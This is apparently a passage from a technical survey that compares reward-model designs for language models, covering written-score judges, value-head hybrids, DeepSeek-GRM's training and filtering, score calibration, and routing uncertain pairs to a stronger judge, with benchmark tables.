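Unlike a value head's scores, written scores often tie, even on a fine scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference labels. With four responses to choose from, at least two nearly always tied for the top score, so the winner was often picked at random. Selecting by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

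GPT-5 could often tell apart responses that its written scores had tied when it saw them together. In a second test, Landesberg showed it 7,000 pairs side by side and asked which response was better. In 3,662 of those pairs, the separate scores had tied even though the reference labels differed. GPT-5 named a winner in 97.9% of these cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%. A value head's scores aren't rounded like written ones, but the extra decimal places help only if they rank near-ties better than chance.

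A value head can also learn directly from preference pairs, because the Bradley-Terry loss requires only a label for which response won. Next-token training requires example text that includes a score, which preference pairs don't provide. Developers of a written-score model must therefore get example scores from another model or let their own model find good ones by trial and error.

A value head scores each response separately, so the responses are easy to sort. A judge that only names the better of two responses can pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves no clear winner. Scores written on a ten-point scale can also be sorted, so the value head has this advantage only over written verdicts.

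Written scores may even be better for comparing responses to different prompts, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix a common zero point across prompts. Liu and colleagues tested this on ReaLMistake, a benchmark for detecting errors in single responses. The metric is roughly how often a sound response scores higher than a faulty one, even when they answer different prompts. Their written-score model, DeepSeek-GRM, reached 72.2%, compared with 69.3% for their plain scalar model. They didn't report a result for CLoud.

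### What it gives up

When a reward model writes its score as text, a reader can follow the critique from a complaint to the number. A hybrid's critique might describe an explanation as clear and concise, but a reader can't tell from that text why the value head then returns 0.0170.

A written explanation can still contradict its verdict, though a reader can at least see the contradiction. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, trained a model to reason about two answers to a question about an image and then name the better one. During training, the reasoning often favoured one answer while the verdict named the other. They added a reward for consistency and used another model to check whether the reasoning and verdict agreed.

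Developers can also change a written score's rules through the prompt. In an early experiment, Liu and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B-it a set of principles for judging each RewardBench Chat Hard pair. Its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 64.0% with principles it had written, and to 68.0% with principles from GPT-4o. The 68.0% figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers had kept only principles that led to the right scores. In a fairer test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.1% when it used principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written.

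Adding a correct answer to the prompt has a much larger effect, raising DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on PPE's checkable answers from 59.8% to 91.6%. A hybrid could also use a reference answer in its critique, but its value head might need retraining, because it would have been trained on critiques written without one.

Third, a hybrid lacks a simple training signal for the critique. When the score is part of the text, developers can reward the whole output for reaching the right verdict. A hybrid's preference loss trains the score but doesn't reward the critique that led to it.

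### How DeepSeek-GRM learns to score

DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles suited to the prompt, then critiques the responses against them and gives each a score from 1 to 10. It can judge one response or several at once.

For the first stage of training, Liu and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write three judgements per example. They discarded judgements that picked the wrong response, along with examples that were too easy. They also collected some judgements by putting the correct choice in the prompt as a hint. With the hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning problems. They combined the remaining 186,000 judgements with about 1.07 million general instruction examples.

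The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. When there are two or more responses, the rule is

reward = +1 if the best response scores higher than every other response

reward = −1 otherwise

Suppose the first of three responses is the best. Scores of 8, 6 and 6 get +1, but 8, 8 and 5 get −1 because the rule penalises a tie for first place. A wider lead doesn't increase the reward, so 9, 2 and 2 get the same as 8, 7 and 7, but the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

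During reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues needed a fairly strong penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, because with a weak one it tended to collapse on some categories, such as Chat in RewardBench. This training raised average accuracy on the four benchmarks from 68.8% to 69.9%. Without the principles, the finished model scored 67.5%. Wang and colleagues found with RM-NLHF that rewarding only the verdict also reinforces flawed critiques that happen to reach the right answer.

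### Three designs on one starting model

Liu and colleagues built all the models below from Gemma-2-27B. Their pairwise judge, which they call "LLM-as-a-Judge", writes which of two responses is better. They trained it in the same two stages as DeepSeek-GRM, although the name suggests a model that is only prompted.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
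| Pairwise judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| CLoud, rebuilt | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples and filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one judgement each, DeepSeek-GRM beat CLoud by 1.2 points on average, but CLoud won on both parts of PPE. CLoud's 2.6-point lead on the part with checkable answers comes mostly from short programming problems, where it scored 59.0% and DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. The two were level on competition mathematics, and DeepSeek-GRM was 2.1 points ahead on graduate-level science.

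DeepSeek-GRM's lead over CLoud on RMB comes from harmlessness, where it ranked 76.1% of pairs correctly, compared with CLoud's 66.1%. CLoud was slightly better on helpfulness. In the comparisons with plain scalar models, adding critiques also helped most on safety, so a value head may not fully use the safety information in a critique.

DeepSeek-GRM's higher average may not come from its written score, because Liu and colleagues could filter its example judgements for correctness but not CLoud's critiques. When they skipped those examples and went straight from general instruction training to reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM scored 68.7%, the same as CLoud. A hybrid could add such a filter without changing how it scores, as Critic-RM does.

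#### A scalar model as the filter

The best result in the table depends on the meta RM, the scalar model that discards the half of DeepSeek-GRM's judgements it rates least likely to be right.

Suppose four judgements give responses A and B scores of 7 and 6, 5 and 8, 8 and 6, and 6 and 7. B wins by 27 to 26. If the meta RM keeps only the first and third judgements, A wins by 15 to 12.

Like CLoud's value head, DeepSeek-GRM's meta RM outputs a scalar that depends on a critique. CLoud uses this scalar as the response's score, while DeepSeek-GRM uses it to select which written scores count towards choosing the winner. Liu and colleagues trained the meta RM partly on judgements from the finished DeepSeek-GRM, so that its training data would resemble the inputs it receives in use. CLoud trains its value head on the model's own critiques for the same reason.

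In RM-NLHF, Wang and colleagues also use a scalar model that reads critiques, but only during training, to predict critique rewards.

The extra samples greatly increase the computation DeepSeek-GRM needs. With 32 samples and no filter, the 27B model scored 88.5% on RewardBench, about the same as the 88.4% a 671B version scored with a single judgement, though the larger model was not trained with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that slow scoring limits the use of such models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Running the samples in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation.

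#### Written verdicts on images and text

*BaseReward* reports similar results for written verdicts. Its overall figures average the results on Multimodal RewardBench and VL-RewardBench. (The same calculation gives its hybrid 63.4%, not the printed 60.4%, which would put the hybrid about 7 points behind the plain model overall.) A model fine-tuned to write only "1" or "2", with no critique, scored 71.2%. R1-Reward, which reasons first, scored 68.3% before reinforcement learning and 76.8% after it, so reasoning helped only once training had rewarded correct verdicts.

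*BaseReward* still chose a plain scalar model for reinforcement learning because it was simpler, took less compute to run, and might close its gap in safety and coding with extra training data.

### Designs in between

#### Regression on a finished critique

Developers can add a small scoring model to a judge without retraining the judge. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) had a frozen judge write a critique and a score, then converted the critique into a list of numbers called an embedding. They trained a regression model to predict human ratings or preferences from the embedding and the written score. They published the work in a journal as *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026).

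One version judges two responses separately. If their critiques have embeddings e₁ and e₂ and their written scores are b₁ and b₂, then

P(1 preferred to 2) = sigmoid(θ · (e₁ − e₂) + w × log(b₁/b₂) + c)

where training sets the weights θ and w and the constant c. Apart from c, this is a Bradley-Terry model in which each response's score is θ · e + w × log b. It works like a value head on a finished critique, with everything beneath it frozen. If θ and c are zero and w is 1, the probability becomes b₁/(b₁ + b₂), so the regression can always fall back on the written scores.

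Sahoo and colleagues tested it on OffsetBias, in which the worse response is fluent but contains a serious flaw, and on Nectar, a set of GPT-4 rankings. They trained the regression on about 680 OffsetBias pairs and 8,390 Nectar pairs.

| Test set and judge | Written scores | Regression | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.5% | 80.0% | 72.3% |
| OffsetBias, Prometheus 7B | 64.8% | 78.3% | 78.8% |
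| Nectar, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Nectar, Prometheus 7B | 62.5% | 71.1% | 75.1% |

The OffsetBias results suggest that a critique can contain useful information that is missing from the score written below it. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, and some from learning how the judge describes the kind of flaw found in this dataset. On Nectar, fine-tuning the judge was better in both cases.

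Predicting ratings more accurately doesn't always improve the ranking of responses. On a set of human-rated summaries, regression cut Prometheus's mean squared error from 6.35 to 2.63, but one measure of rank agreement (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.272 to 0.214. If people rate two summaries 5 and 6 and a judge gives them 2 and 4, the order is right but the mean squared error is 6.5. Predicting 5.5 for both reduces the error to 0.25 but no longer ranks one above the other.

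Other researchers adjust a frozen judge's scores to match human ratings more closely. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) maps a judge's scores so that their overall distribution matches that of human ratings. This can correct a judge that is too generous, but it can't reverse the order of two written scores or break a tie between them. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) instead applies a learned correction to the judge's hidden state before it gives a rating. This correction depends on the response, so it can change the order of two responses. Across 14 benchmarks and four judges, the method raised the mean rank correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579.

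#### Averages over possible scores

A judge's token probabilities contain more detail than the score it writes. Suppose it assigns probability 0.6 to a 7 and 0.4 to an 8 for one response, and 0.9 and 0.1 for another. It would write 7 for both under greedy decoding, but their expected scores are 7.4 and 7.1.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* attributes most of the benefit of expected scores to breaking ties. On pairs where the discrete methods didn't tie, they were about as accurate as the expected score. But writing out reasoning first narrows the distribution, so a judge whose reasoning supports a 7 may put nearly all its probability on that score. Liu and colleagues found only a small gain when they used token probabilities with their pairwise judge, from 67.6% to 68.1% with eight samples.

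Chiang and colleagues train their judge, TRACT, with a loss that penalises the squared difference between the expected score and the reference score. The method is close to a value head, since both convert a hidden state into a continuous number, but TRACT uses the language-modelling head's existing weights and keeps the score on the written scale.

#### Critiques only when the quick score is uncertain

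Writing a critique for every response wastes compute if most comparisons are easy. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8B scalar model to compare two responses and estimate how unfamiliar each pair was. When a pair was too far from the training data, they sent it to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons in text before giving a verdict.

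They used a model that compares pairs because uncertainty is hard to define for single Bradley-Terry scores. Two equally good models can give the same response very different scores only because they add different constants for that prompt. They also measured how unfamiliar a comparison was rather than how close it was, because a stronger judge may not help when people disagree.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench, uncertain pairs sent | RewardBench, random pairs sent | Time with uncertain pairs |
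|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 seconds |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 seconds |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 seconds |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 seconds |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 seconds |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 achieved most of the possible gain in a little over half the time. On the harder RM-Bench, sending 44.1% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, but sending every pair would have raised it to 88.1%. The benefit was smaller in reinforcement learning. Consulting DeepSeek-R1 on 18.3% of pairs raised the trained model's ArenaHard win rate from 28.1% to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when Xu and colleagues chose a similar number of pairs at random.

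A reward model that writes critiques and scores with a value head could score the response alone first, then write a critique only when that score is uncertain. The fast-slow model from Wu, Zhang and colleagues applies this idea to written verdicts. A value head used this way would need to be trained both with and without critiques, which DeScore already does by sometimes hiding them.

### What current systems use

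Published descriptions of working systems mention plain scalar and written-judgement models more often than hybrids. *BaseReward* lists the reward methods behind several multimodal models from 2025 and doesn't identify any as a hybrid. Seed1.5-VL and Keye-VL used written-judgement models, and Seed1.5-VL also compared responses with reference answers. MiMo-VL had one reward model for text and another for multimodal tasks, while GLM-4.1V-Thinking used different methods for different kinds of data.

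Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning on preference labels as the mainstream method for training written-judgement models. Researchers are still working on hybrids, and LatentRM and DeScore both appeared in 2026. None of these papers shows which design the developers of the strongest closed models use.
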